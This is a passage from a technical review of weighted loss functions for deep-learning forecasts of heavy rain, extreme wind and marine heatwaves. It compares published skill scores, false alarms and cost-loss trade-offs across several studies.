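|---|---|---|
| Squared error in mm/h | 2.9 mm/h | 11.0 mm/h |
| Squared error on the radar scale | 1.3 mm/h | 4.8 mm/h |
| Absolute error on either scale | 1 mm/h | 20 mm/h |
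| Sum of squared and absolute error on the radar scale | 1 mm/h | 6.3 mm/h |

The last row is the closest to HKO-7. With that loss, an ideally trained network forecasts more than 10 mm/h when the chance of 20 mm/h is above about 11 percent, compared with 56 percent without weights. The weights therefore have roughly the same effect as lowering the warning threshold, but the size of the effect also depends on the scale of the data. HKO-7's weights will have a stronger effect in a network that forecasts plain millimetres.

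#### The same network with and without weights

Shi and colleagues trained one design, ConvGRU, both ways. ConvGRU passes information from each radar image to the next, much like the ConvLSTM in the Korean experiments. They compared it with repeating the last image and with optical flow, the conventional method, which estimates how the rain areas are moving and extends that motion.

| Forecaster | CSI, 0.5 mm/h | CSI, 5 mm/h | CSI, 10 mm/h | CSI, 30 mm/h |
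|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last image repeated | 0.402 | 0.240 | 0.157 | 0.069 |
| Optical flow | 0.476 | 0.315 | 0.215 | 0.107 |
| ConvGRU, ordinary losses | 0.548 | 0.353 | 0.214 | 0.071 |
| ConvGRU, balanced losses | 0.549 | 0.372 | 0.279 | 0.178 |
| TrajGRU, balanced losses | 0.553 | 0.375 | 0.284 | 0.186 |

Without weights, ConvGRU is clearly better than optical flow on light rain, level with it at 10 mm/h, and no better than repeating the last image at 30 mm/h. The balanced losses multiply its CSI at 30 mm/h by 2.5, a gain of 0.106. The standard deviation over three training runs of the balanced network is 0.002, so variation between runs can't explain the gain. TrajGRU, the new architecture that the paper introduces, adds only 0.008 at that threshold.

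The cost seems negligible. At 0.5 mm/h, CSI is 0.548 without weights and 0.549 with them, and HSS slips from 0.676 to 0.670. (The paper prints the HSS formula without its factor of 2, but the scores themselves fit the standard definition.)

### Why the cost looks so small

The weights are part of the explanation. HKO-7 gives a weight of 1 to both dry pixels and pixels with up to 2 mm/h of rain, so its weights don't directly favour light rain over no rain. The class weights of Tang and colleagues did favour light rain, which lowered CSI for ordinary rain on the German data. In Hong Kong, the weights change the forecast at 0.5 mm/h only where heavier rain is also possible.

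The rest of the explanation is that Shi and colleagues report CSI and HSS but not POD, FAR or frequency bias. If a network gains enough hits to offset its extra false alarms, its CSI stays level or rises, so CSI doesn't reveal the false alarms. The drop in HSS suggests that this happened. For a given CSI and event frequency, HSS is lower when a forecaster predicts the event more often, so the balanced network probably forecast light rain over a larger area.

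*AlignPre* (2026), which trains rain models on a loss built from these scores, includes a short derivation of when extra warnings improve CSI and when they improve FAR. They raise CSI if their ratio of hits to false alarms is above the current CSI. They improve FAR only if that ratio is above the ratio for the existing warnings, which is always a higher threshold. For the selective forecaster from the beginning, the thresholds are 0.167 for CSI and 0.25 for FAR. Extra warnings at points with a 14 to 20 percent chance of heavy rain would therefore raise its CSI but worsen its FAR.

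Frequency bias, the ratio of forecast to observed rain area, would show how much of a CSI gain comes from forecasting more rain. The HKO-7 results don't include it, but *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* does. At two heavy thresholds, AlphaPre forecast only 0.23 and 0.10 times the observed area, and the paper's new model forecast 0.35 and 0.21 times. The new model still forecast too little heavy rain, so overforecasting does not explain its higher CSI.

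The scores also leave out false alarms on dry days, because Shi and colleagues used rain gauges to select only rainy days, 993 of them over the seven years. They suggest that a separate model could first predict whether the next day will be rainy. This is reasonable, but that model would make mistakes too.

The results table reports B-MSE and B-MAE but not ordinary squared or absolute error. The balanced network naturally does better on these weighted errors, with a B-MSE of 5,951 against 9,087 for the unweighted network. By the argument about the conditional mean, the unweighted network should have the lower ordinary error, but the table doesn't show by how much. Shi and colleagues did compute ordinary errors, because they report how closely each error's ranking of forecasters matches the ranking by CSI. At 30 mm/h the rank correlation with CSI was −0.01 for ordinary squared error and −0.84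 for B-MSE, where −1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence that ordinary squared error is useless for choosing a rainstorm forecaster, but it doesn't measure how much worse the weights make forecasts in ordinary weather.

#### The same weights on Korean radar

A later Korean study, *Key factors for quantitative precipitation nowcasting using ground weather radar data* (2023), found a clearer drawback. Han, Im and colleagues trained a U-Net and a ConvLSTM on radar images from the summers of 2012 to 2018, then tested forecasts up to two hours ahead on the summers of 2020 to 2022. They compared ordinary squared error with B-MSE, which used HKO-7's weights.

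For both networks, ordinary squared error gave the better CSI at rates up to 5 mm/h, and B-MSE did for heavier rain. Networks trained with squared error forecast too little rain, and those trained with B-MSE forecast too much. Averaging the outputs of networks trained on the two losses gave a more balanced result. Both losses still produced blurred maps at longer lead times because both train a network to predict an average of the possible outcomes, weighted in the case of B-MSE.

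Intensity weights have nonetheless become standard in nowcasting. A survey also called *Deep learning for precipitation nowcasting* (2024) traces them from HKO-7 to later models such as DGMR. DGMR, a DeepMind system that generates radar maps, clips the rain rate at 24 mm/h in its weighted loss. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a six-hour forecasting system for extreme rain, still uses a weighted sum of squared and absolute errors, though its weights rise only from 1 to 10.

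Dit-Yan Yeung and Wai-kin Wong, who co-wrote the HKO-7 paper, later co-wrote a paper with Yan and colleagues that proposes replacing both ordinary and weighted squared error. The proposed loss splits the forecast and observed maps into waves of different lengths and compares the strength of those waves, which penalizes overly smooth forecasts. Another term compares the overall structure of the maps to keep the rain in the right place. Yan and colleagues report better skill scores and more realistic maps, with slightly worse point-by-point accuracy.

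### Continuous weights for global rain forecasts

HKO-7's weights jump from one rain band to the next. Hess and Boers (2022), in *Deep Learning for Improving Numerical Weather Prediction of Heavy Rainfall*, used a smooth weight instead. Since the frequency of rain amounts falls roughly exponentially as the amount increases, they made the weight grow exponentially with the observed amount y, up to a cap of 1:

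w(y) = min(0.007 e^(0.048 y), 1).

The U-Net corrects rain forecasts for up to 12 hours ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It is trained to match satellite estimates of rain between 50° south and 50° north. The largest weight in its loss is about 143 times that of a dry point. The loss also includes a structural similarity term, which compares the mean, variation and pattern of two maps at several scales and penalises blur.

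Hess and Boers report that the method improved skill on heavy rain by factors from two to more than six, with the largest factors for the rarest events. The baseline is the average of the physics model's ten simulations, and averaging smooths out heavy rain as squared-error training does. They acknowledge that the individual simulations don't have this damping. The comparison with their own U-Net trained on squared error is more informative about the loss. The scores below are for the heaviest 5 percent of rainy three-hour periods at each grid point. The frequency bias is calculated from POD and FAR.

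| Forecaster | HSS | CSI | POD | FAR | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics model, average of ten runs | 0.067 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.778 | 0.18 |
| Quantile mapping | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.163 | 0.840 | 1.02 |
| U-Net, squared error | 0.113 | 0.061 | 0.066 | 0.567 | 0.15 |
| U-Net, structural similarity | 0.174 | 0.097 | 0.115 | 0.622 | 0.30 |
| U-Net, weighted error and structural similarity | 0.192 | 0.108 | 0.139 | 0.673 | 0.43 |

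The full loss raises HSS by a factor of 1.7 over ordinary squared error. Most of that gain comes from the structural term, which reaches an HSS of 0.174 on its own. Adding the weighted error improves HSS by only about 10 percent at this threshold. The weights matter more for the rarest events, where the full loss did best. Structural similarity alone did best for events below the top 5 percent.

For every 1,000 heavy-rain events, the U-Net trained with squared error had 66 hits and 86 false alarms, while the U-Net trained with the full loss had 139 hits and 286 false alarms. Hess and Boers consider the extra hits worth the extra false alarms. The full-loss network still forecast heavy rain less than half as often as it occurred. Its root-mean-square error was 1.439, about 5 percent worse than the squared-error network's 1.372 and only slightly better than the physics model's 1.457.

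Quantile mapping, a much simpler correction that needs no neural network, replaces each forecast amount with the observed amount of the same rank in past data. The mapped forecasts predicted heavy rain about as often as heavy rain occurred and had the highest POD in the table, but 84 percent of their heavy-rain predictions were wrong. The mapping did not improve the model's information about where the rain would fall.

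Hess and Boers also tried the weighted squared error without the structural term, and it produced large biases. Limiting the size of the weights was crucial for stable training. When Wessel and colleagues adapted this weight to wind forecasting, their forecasts strongly overpredicted extremes.

### The United States: a weight that stops at three

Bias from large weights was also the main concern in the design of HRRRCast, a learned forecasting system from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and partner institutes. *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest version. HRRRCast learns to imitate the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), NOAA's physics model with a 3 km grid over the contiguous United States. HRRRCast forecasts up to 48 hours ahead, much further than the Hong Kong networks.

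Over 90 percent of the training samples are low-intensity cases. The loss is a squared error whose weight rises along a smooth S-shaped curve from about 1 for common values to 3 for extremes. Only reflectivity and hourly rain get this weight, because they have the most extreme values and matter most for severe-weather forecasts. The other variables, such as temperature, wind and humidity, keep the ordinary squared error. Reflectivity, the strength of the radar signal, is measured in dBZ, and its weight starts rising at around 20 dBZ, which is between 1 and 2 mm/h of rain by the Hong Kong conversion.

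#### Why the weight has a cap

Carpenter and colleagues first preferred a weight that kept growing with intensity. It made the forecast reflectivity and rain unrealistically strong, so they switched to a curve that levels off. They then compared caps of 3 and 5 on a 6 km version of the model, which takes less compute to train. With a cap of 5, the overall distribution of reflectivity 18 hours ahead was further from the reference than with a cap of 3. They contrast their choice with weights of up to 800 in some nowcasting systems. HKO-7's largest weight is 30.

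The w(y)g(y) rule may explain why an uncapped weight does this. HRRRCast is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so each run gives a different plausible forecast. If such a model were ideally trained with a weighted loss, its forecasts would roughly follow the reweighted distribution. A heavy outcome with a true chance of 10 percent would then appear in 25 percent of runs with a weight of 3, 36 percent with a weight of 5 and 53 percent with a weight of 10. When the weight grows without limit, the most extreme values gain the most, and the model generates storms too strong to be likely.

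#### Extremes, false alarms and common weather

The tuning experiments measured the fractions skill score (FSS), which compares the share of a neighbourhood that exceeds a threshold in the forecast with the share in the observations. A perfect forecast scores 1. Unlike CSI, FSS doesn't penalise a forecast for placing a storm a few kilometres out of position.

Weighted training consistently gave a higher FSS than unweighted training, especially after the first few hours. A cap of 3 was generally best for reflectivity, most clearly at high thresholds. For hourly rain, caps of 3 and 5 were about equal. Carpenter and colleagues present these results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with the 2.5-fold rise in Hong Kong.

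They don't report how weighting changes FAR, and FSS is a weak substitute. If a forecast has *k* times the observed heavy-rain share in every neighbourhood, its FSS is 2k/(1 + k²), which is 0.8 whether the forecast has half or twice the right area. Weighting could therefore replace underforecasting with overforecasting without changing the score. The comparison of distributions partly fills this gap, since the cap of 3 shifted the extremes only moderately. But a distribution can be right overall while the heavy rain falls in the wrong places, as with quantile mapping.

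The weighting seems to have done little harm to forecasts of common weather. In the tuning experiments, FSS also improved at the lightest thresholds, 20 dBZ and 0.6 mm/h. Carpenter and colleagues don't compare temperature or wind errors with and without the weights, although the same network predicts those variables and the weighted ones.

The finished system has been evaluated over a longer period, but those results don't isolate the effect of the loss weights. Between March and October 2026, the average of several of its runs beat HRRR, the physics model, on humidity, dewpoint and wind speed near the ground. That version also had a finer training grid, nine years of training data instead of three and a revised architecture, and it was compared with HRRR instead of an unweighted HRRRCast.

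HRRRCast's results at high intensities are mixed. A single run had a higher CSI than HRRR at 20 dBZ, about the same at 30 dBZ and a slightly lower one at 40 dBZ, which is about 27 mm/h by the Hong Kong conversion. The average of several runs had a higher CSI than HRRR up to 40 dBZ, but at 45 dBZ the CSI of all the forecasts approached zero. In the two most recent months, HRRRCast did better than HRRR on hourly rain up to about 3 inches (76 mm) an hour.

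The best evidence on false alarms comes from comparing HRRRCast's forecasts of three-hour rain totals with those of HREF, NOAA's ensemble of several physics models. When HRRRCast gave its highest probabilities of more than 25.4 mm, that much rain fell only about 39 percent of the time, compared with about 16 percent for HREF. Both systems were overconfident about the heaviest rain, but HRRRCast was much less so. Weighted training should push probabilities for heavy rain too high, but HRRRCast's runs are also too similar to one another, which also makes its highest probabilities too high. Overall, HRRRCast forecast slightly too little rain, whereas HREF forecast too much.

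Carpenter and colleagues also think the need for weights depends on the region covered by the training data. Most of the United States is dry at any given moment, so storms contribute only a small part of the loss. They cite WoFSCast, a network trained on small windows around active storms, which predicts strong reflectivity well and doesn't face this imbalance. HKO-7 includes only rainy days, which also removes some of the dry background, but the unweighted network trained on it still failed at 30 mm/h.

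## Extreme wind and marine heatwaves: the cost of weighting

The Hong Kong study of intensity weights reports CSI, which can stay level while false alarms multiply, so it shows little about the weights' drawbacks. Two studies of other hazards give more evidence. One forecasts strong wind over central Europe up to 12 hours ahead, and the other forecasts marine heatwaves around New Zealand up to six months ahead. Each trains one network design with many losses and changes little else.

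### Nine losses on one wind network

Scheepens, Schicker and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting a deep convolutional RNN model with imbalanced regression loss*, trained a ConvLSTM on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They used 1979 to 2010 for training, 2011 to 2018 for early stopping, and 2019 and 2020 for testing. The network receives 12 hourly maps of wind speed about 100 m above the ground and forecasts the next 12. Each map has 64 by 64 points, about 28 km apart.

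They defined an extreme by its rarity at each grid point, for example wind above the local 99th percentile. This gives every point the same share of extremes, though an "extreme" wind inland may be harmless. A fixed threshold of around 25 m/s, the speed at which most turbines shut down, would select winds almost only at sea in these data. They also rescaled the wind speeds at each point to a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

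The two plain losses were squared error and absolute error. Scheepens and colleagues then multiplied each of them by one of two weights. If the observed wind lies between the local percentiles k and k + 1, with k at least 50, the weights are

inverse weight = 50 / (100 − k)

linear weight = k − 49.

All winds below the median have a weight of 1.

| Observed wind | Inverse weight | Linear weight |
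|---|---|---|
| Below the 50th percentile | 1 | 1 |
| 75th percentile | 2 | 26 |
| 90th percentile | 5 | 41 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 46 |
| 99th percentile and above | 50 | 50 |

The inverse and linear weights both run from 1 to 50, but the strongest 1 percent of winds receive 18 percent of the total weight under the inverse scheme and 4 percent under the linear one. The linear scheme gives an hour at the 75th percentile of wind speed half the weight of a storm.

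### Squared error-relevance area

The remaining three losses are versions of the squared error-relevance area (SERA). SERA starts from a relevance function φ(y), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the observed value y becomes more extreme. Scheepens and colleagues set the relevance to its maximum at the 99th percentile and tried the 90th, 75th and 50th percentiles as the point where it starts to rise. For any cut-off t between 0 and 1, SER(t) is the sum of squared errors over the observations with a relevance of at least t. SERA is the area under that curve:

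SERA = ∫ SER(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

The definition looks unlike a weighted loss, but it is one. An observation counts towards SER(t) for every t from 0 up to its own relevance, so it contributes its squared error multiplied by φ(y):

SERA = Σ φ(y) (ŷ − y)²,

where ŷ is the forecast. Observations with a relevance of 0 therefore have no weight at all. Scheepens and colleagues point out that the integral starts at t = 0, where every observation counts, but a single point adds nothing to an integral. If relevance starts to rise at the 90th percentile, a forecast of very strong wind costs nothing in the calmer 90 percent of hours. Only the windy hours restrain the network, along with its tendency to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

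### What the weights bought

The table shows scores for wind above the local 95th and 99th percentiles, over all 12 lead times. The last row is for a forecast that repeats the latest observed map.

| Loss | POD, 95th | FAR, 95th | Bias, 95th | CSI, 95th | POD, 99th | FAR, 99th | Bias, 99th | CSI, 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.565 | 0.257 | 0.761 | 0.473 | 0.371 | 0.282 | 0.517 | 0.324 |
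| Absolute error | 0.580 | 0.242 | 0.765 | 0.489 | 0.419 | 0.279 | 0.582 | 0.361 |
| Inverse weights, squared | 0.735 | 0.420 | 1.267 | 0.480 | 0.531 | 0.450 | 0.966 | 0.370 |
| Inverse weights, absolute | 0.761 | 0.432 | 1.341 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.473 | 1.108 | 0.383 |
| Linear weights, squared | 0.583 | 0.270 | 0.799 | 0.479 | 0.389 | 0.289 | 0.546 | 0.336 |
| Linear weights, absolute | 0.612 | 0.292 | 0.864 | 0.488 | 0.408 | 0.289 | 0.574 | 0.350 |
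| SERA from the 50th | 0.712 | 0.436 | 1.263 | 0.459 | 0.467 | 0.394 | 0.771 | 0.359 |
| SERA from the 75th | 0.844 | 0.572 | 1.973 | 0.397 | 0.527 | 0.464 | 0.983 | 0.362 |
| SERA from the 90th | 0.945 | 0.716 | 3.328 | 0.279 | 0.614 | 0.608 | 1.567 | 0.314 |
| Last map repeated | 0.523 | 0.503 | 1.052 | 0.342 | 0.408 | 0.611 | 1.049 | 0.248 |

The plain networks did not collapse, even for events that occur about 1 percent of the time. Wind changes more smoothly than rain, and repeating the last map catches 41 percent of the 99th-percentile events. The plain networks still forecast too few extremes, with a frequency bias of 0.52 to 0.58 at that threshold.

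Scheepens and colleagues conclude that inverse weighting gave the best balance, with weighted absolute error slightly ahead of weighted squared error. Weighted absolute error had the higher CSI of the two at every threshold, but mostly by 0.002 to 0.013, and they report a single test result for each loss, so the smaller gaps may be chance. Plain absolute error had the best CSI of all the losses at every threshold up to the 95th percentile, and inverse weighting improved CSI only at the 99th percentile and beyond.

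#### About two false alarms for each extra hit

POD and frequency bias together give the number of hits and false alarms per 1,000 events. The next table compares inverse-weighted absolute error with plain absolute error.

| Threshold | Extra hits | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra hit | CSI, plain | CSI, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 98 | 187 | 1.9 | 0.653 | 0.635 |
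| 90th percentile | 153 | 318 | 2.1 | 0.557 | 0.540 |
| 95th percentile | 181 | 395 | 2.2 | 0.489 | 0.482 |
| 99th percentile | 164 | 362 | 2.2 | 0.361 | 0.383 |
| 99.9th percentile | 47 | 78 | 1.7 | 0.192 | 0.219 |

Weighting adds about 2.2 false alarms for each extra hit, and this number hardly changes with the wind threshold. The extra warnings therefore have a ratio of hits to false alarms of about 0.45, and they raise CSI only where the plain network's CSI is lower than that. CSI falls slightly at the 95th percentile, where the plain network scores above 0.45, and rises at the 99th, where it scores below.

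FAR rose with the threshold, from 0.18 at the median to 0.47 at the 99th percentile. Over-forecasting peaked at the 95th percentile, with a frequency bias of 1.34. At the 99.9th percentile, even the weighted network forecast fewer than half as many events as occurred. Its POD there was 0.262, no better than the 0.268 from repeating the last map.

Linear weights changed the forecasts in the wrong part of the wind-speed range. When used with absolute error, they gave a frequency bias of 1.51 for wind above the median. At the 90th percentile they added 56 hits and 106 false alarms per 1,000 events, and at the 99th they lost 11 hits. Scheepens and colleagues tried only one slope, so a steeper one might do better.

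Catching the last few events can add many false alarms. With relevance starting at the 90th percentile, SERA caught 945 of every 1,000 events at the 95th percentile but raised 2,383 false alarms. That was 5.8 more false alarms for each extra hit than with plain squared error, and almost 10 more than with inverse-weighted absolute error, which already caught 761 events. Starting the relevance at the median lowered the figure against plain squared error to 2.4, because more of the ordinary hours then had some weight.

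#### Longer lead times

As lead time grew from 1 to 12 hours, the weighted networks lost less of their hit rate than the plain networks did, but their FAR and frequency bias rose much more. As the wind becomes harder to predict, a plain network's forecast moves toward the conditional mean and it issues fewer warnings, while a weighted network keeps issuing them on weaker evidence.

Inverse weighting did not visibly lower CSI relative to the plain networks at any lead time, and it substantially improved CSI at the 99th percentile. SERA often lowered CSI.

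Scores over all hours may also overstate every forecaster's skill. Scheepens and colleagues point out that in most samples with extreme wind, the wind is already extreme in the input maps. An early-warning system needs to catch the onset of strong wind, and the scores do not separate onsets from ongoing events.

### When the score hides the false alarms

Scheepens and colleagues also measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE) separately for different ranges of observed wind. The units are standard deviations.

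| Loss | 50th–75th | 90th–95th | 95th–99th | 99th–99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.456 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.615 |
| Inverse weights, absolute | 0.508 | 0.393 | 0.369 | 0.415 |
| Linear weights, absolute | 0.400 | 0.328 | 0.392 | 0.532 |
| SERA from the 90th | 0.738 | 0.475 | 0.306 | 0.290 |

Inverse weighting cut the error for the strongest winds in the table by a third and raised it by 11 percent for winds just above the median. SERA from the 90th percentile looks best for the strongest winds, but 61 percent of its 99th-percentile warnings were false alarms. Those false alarms don't count against it in the table because each column includes only hours when the wind really was that strong. The study gives no errors for the calmer half of the hours, so the effect on the overall average error is unknown.

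Scoring only the cases where an extreme occurred rewards a forecaster for predicting extremes all the time, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Wessel and colleagues measured the effect by training models to forecast British wind with Hess and Boers' outcome weights. Their models forecast a whole probability distribution, so they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares that distribution with the observed value. On days with extreme wind, the weighted model's CRPS was 26.3 percent better than the ordinary model's. On the full test set, the weighted model's Brier score, the squared error of the forecast probability of an extreme, was 18 percent worse.

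#### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A different kind of weight keeps the penalty for false alarms. The weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the wind is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed wind y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the threshold z and not on the outcome y. On a calm day, a forecast that gives a 30 percent chance of wind above 20 m/s still pays the full weighted penalty at 20 m/s. The true distribution therefore has the lowest average loss, as it does without weights.

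A model too simple to fit the true distribution can't be accurate everywhere, so improving it on extremes can make it worse elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues found this "body-tail trade-off" in linear models trained with weighted losses, which improved on extremes and got worse at moderate wind. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, found the same with linear models that correct 48-hour winter forecasts at Dutch weather stations. They used the Brier skill score, which is 0 for a forecast as good as the reference and negative for a worse one. A model trained only on thresholds from 12 m/s upwards scored about 0.2 above 15 m/s but around −0.5 at lower speeds.

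The trade-off almost disappeared with an average of ten convolutional neural networks, which can represent more complicated relationships than linear models. The networks' scores matched those from unweighted training up to 12 m/s and were better above that. The chosen weight was very mild, rising from about 1.16 at 0 m/s to 1.89 at 20 m/s, a ratio of 1.6, whereas one of the weights tuned for linear models has a ratio of about 50. The gain was modest, and the scores above 15 m/s are uncertain because such winds are rare. The linear model trained only on high thresholds was still the best above 17 m/s.

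### Marine heatwaves around New Zealand

A marine heatwave is a period of unusually warm sea, which can kill corals and kelp and damage fish and mussel farms. In *A Study on Monthly Marine Heatwave Forecasts in New Zealand*, Ning, Vetrova and colleagues (2025) forecast the monthly temperature anomaly (the difference from the usual temperature for that month) at 12 places around the country. They counted a month as a heatwave if its anomaly was above the 90th percentile.

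Ning and colleagues used an ocean reconstruction covering 1871 to 2010, training on the first 112 years and testing on the last 28. Their network is small and fully connected, meaning every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Its inputs are six months of anomalies from the 12 places and from eight others in the Tasman Sea and the Pacific. They trained five networks for each loss and averaged their forecasts.

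#### Two losses called balanced MSE

One of the losses is called balanced mean squared error (MSE), the name that the Hong Kong study gave to squared error with a larger weight for heavier rain. Ning and colleagues used a different loss with the same name. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, derived it for tasks such as estimating age from photographs, where most training pictures show adults. It has no sample weights:

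L = −ln N(y; ŷ, σ²) + ln ∫ N(y′; ŷ, σ²) p(y′) dy′.

N(y; ŷ, σ²) is a normal distribution around the forecast ŷ, and p is the distribution of observed values in the training data. The first term is ordinary squared error, up to scale and a constant. The second term is large when the forecast lies among common training values, so it pushes forecasts toward rare values. If all values are equally common, the second term is constant and the loss reduces to ordinary squared error.

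For anomalies that follow a normal distribution around 0, the loss makes an ideally trained network forecast m / R², where m is the conditional mean, which plain squared error would forecast, and R² is the share of the variation in the anomalies that the inputs explain. The loss therefore stretches forecasts more when the sea is less predictable. Measured against the error of a constant forecast, the plain network's R² is about 0.62 one month ahead and 0.14 three months ahead, which gives stretch factors of about 1.6 and 7. Ren and colleagues designed the loss for a test in which all values are equally common, but extremes are much rarer in the real sea.

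#### Scaling weights

Ning and colleagues also proposed their own loss, a squared error whose weight grows with the observed anomaly y:

weight = (w |y|^α)^β.

The factor w is 1.5 for heatwaves, 1.25 for anomalies between the 80th and 90th percentiles and 1 otherwise. The three tested settings of α and β make the weight grow with |y| to the power 0.75, 1 or 2.

A month with an average temperature has almost no weight in this loss, much as in SERA. Cold extremes also have large weights, so the loss can push forecasts down as well as up. If we ignore w and the signal is weak, the best forecast is about (1 + αβ) times the conditional mean. The three settings therefore stretch the forecasts by factors of about 1.75, 2 and 3. Unlike balanced MSE, they don't stretch them much more when the sea is less predictable.

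#### Average conditions against heatwaves

The table gives the averages over the 12 places. The first row is a forecast that repeats the anomaly observed one, three or six months earlier. Each power is a value of the exponent αβ in the scaling weights.

| Forecaster | MSE, 1 month | CSI, 1 month | MSE, 3 months | CSI, 3 months | MSE, 6 months | CSI, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier anomaly repeated | 0.298 | 0.389 | 0.809 | 0.146 | 1.018 | 0.113 |
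| Squared error | 0.279 | 0.256 | 0.637 | 0 | 0.716 | 0 |
| Absolute error | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.738 | 0 | 0.738 | 0 |
| Balanced MSE (Ren) | 0.368 | 0.377 | 1.023 | 0.069 | 0.714 | 0 |
| Scaling weights, power 0.75 | 0.314 | 0.371 | 0.736 | 0.087 | 0.841 | 0.022 |
| Scaling weights, power 1 | 0.336 | 0.370 | 0.818 | 0.117 | 1.040 | 0.068 |
| Scaling weights, power 2 | 0.468 | 0.339 | 1.249 | 0.136 | 1.528 | 0.097 |

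One month ahead, the model trained with plain squared error did better than repetition in average conditions and much worse on heatwaves. Balanced MSE raised the heatwave CSI by 0.121 and the average squared error by 32 percent. Scaling weights with a power of 0.75 raised the CSI by 0.115 and the error by 13 percent. A power of 2 was worse on both measures.

Ning and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for heatwaves and 1.25 for the band below, without scaling. For forecasts one month ahead, this raised the CSI only from 0.256 to 0.259 and left the average error the same. A weight of 1.5 hardly moves the conditional mean, whereas the Hong Kong weights reach 30.

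None of the networks beat repetition on average heatwave CSI at any lead time. However, balanced MSE and the two milder scaling weights beat it one month ahead on suspected heatwaves, a looser category that starts at the 80th percentile, with CSIs of 0.493 to 0.500 compared with 0.480 for repetition.

At longer lead times, many networks gave the same forecast for every month, which Ning and colleagues call perfect underfitting. This happened in 38 percent of the networks trained on plain squared error for three-month forecasts and 95 percent of those for six-month forecasts. These networks still had a much lower average error than repeating the earlier anomaly as the forecast. When the earlier anomaly carries almost no information about the new one, repeating it gives about twice the squared error of a constant forecast, because both anomalies vary around the mean.

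Balanced MSE became erratic three months ahead, as the stretch of about 7 would suggest. About 58 percent of its networks gave constant forecasts, and at Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, its squared error was 2.68, compared with 1.27 for a constant forecast. Scaling weights with a power of 1 or 2 kept the networks from giving constant forecasts, but the forecasts weren't necessarily useful. Six months ahead, forecasts made with a power of 2 had more than twice the error of a constant forecast and did worse than repetition on both scores. Ning and colleagues used the same learning rate and other settings for all losses, and they acknowledge that each loss may need its own.

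#### Recovering the hits and false alarms

Ning and colleagues don't report counts of hits or false alarms, but many can be recovered from their CSI values, which are ratios of whole numbers printed to four decimals. A forecast that repeats last month's anomaly predicts as many heatwave months as occur, give or take one, so its CSI can be used to work out the number of real heatwave months. At Cook Strait, this forecast has a CSI of 0.4043, or 19/47, which implies 33 heatwave months. Plain squared error has a CSI of 11/35, from 11 hits and 2 false alarms, and Balanced MSE has 22/57, from 22 hits and 24 false alarms.

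At nine of the 12 places, only one plausible set of counts fits the published scores. The table sums the counts from those nine places for forecasts one month ahead, covering about 458 heatwave months.

| Forecaster | Hits | False alarms | POD | FAR | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month repeated | 282 | 177 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Squared error | 134 | 34 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
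| Balanced MSE (Ren) | 333 | 305 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.39 |
| Scaling weights, power 0.75 | 278 | 206 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1.06 |

Compared with plain squared error, balanced MSE produced 199 more hits and 271 more false alarms, or 1.4 extra false alarms per extra hit. Scaling weights produced 144 more hits and 172 more false alarms, or 1.2 per extra hit. The results from the nine places probably overstate the benefit of weighting slightly. At Otago Peninsula, one of the three places left out, plain squared error had a higher CSI (0.410) than balanced MSE (0.323) or the scaling weights (0.370).

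Heatwaves made up about 15 percent of the test months at these places, more than the 10 percent that the definition suggests, because the sea had warmed since the training period. At Taranaki, the last 28 years averaged about 0.5°C above the earlier baseline, and roughly a quarter of the months counted as heatwaves. Some of the benefit of stretching the forecasts may therefore come from offsetting the warming rather than from handling rare events better. A given CSI is also less impressive when heatwaves are more frequent. Always forecasting a heatwave would score about 0.15 at these nine places, more than any forecaster's six-month average over all 12 places.

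### When to accept the trade

Suppose that preparing for an event costs C and avoids a loss of L if the event comes. An extra hit then gains L − C, and an extra false alarm costs C. If each extra hit brings r extra false alarms, the trade pays only if

L > (1 + r) C.

| Change of forecaster | Extra false alarms per extra hit | Loss must exceed the cost of preparing by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Wind above the 95th percentile: absolute error to inverse weights | 2.2 | 3.2 |
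| Wind above the 95th percentile: inverse weights to SERA from the 90th | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Heatwaves: squared error to balanced MSE | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Heatwaves: last month repeated to balanced MSE | 2.5 | 3.5 |

A wind farm might accept inverse weights if it can reschedule maintenance cheaply, but perhaps not if it has to shut down its turbines for every warning, since it would then lose hours of production to each false alarm. For heatwaves, Ning and colleagues mention collecting healthy specimens to restock damaged habitats, which is probably cheap compared with losing a habitat. Changing a fish farm's production for the season costs more and needs a more reliable warning.

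Scaling weights seem worthwhile for heatwaves when compared with plain squared error, but not when compared with repeating last month's anomaly. At the nine places, they have 4 fewer hits and 29 more false alarms than repetition, so a user who only wants heatwave warnings there has no reason to use them. The result differs at some places. At Stewart Island, in the far south, scaling weights had 27 hits and 21 false alarms, compared with 20 and 12 for repetition.

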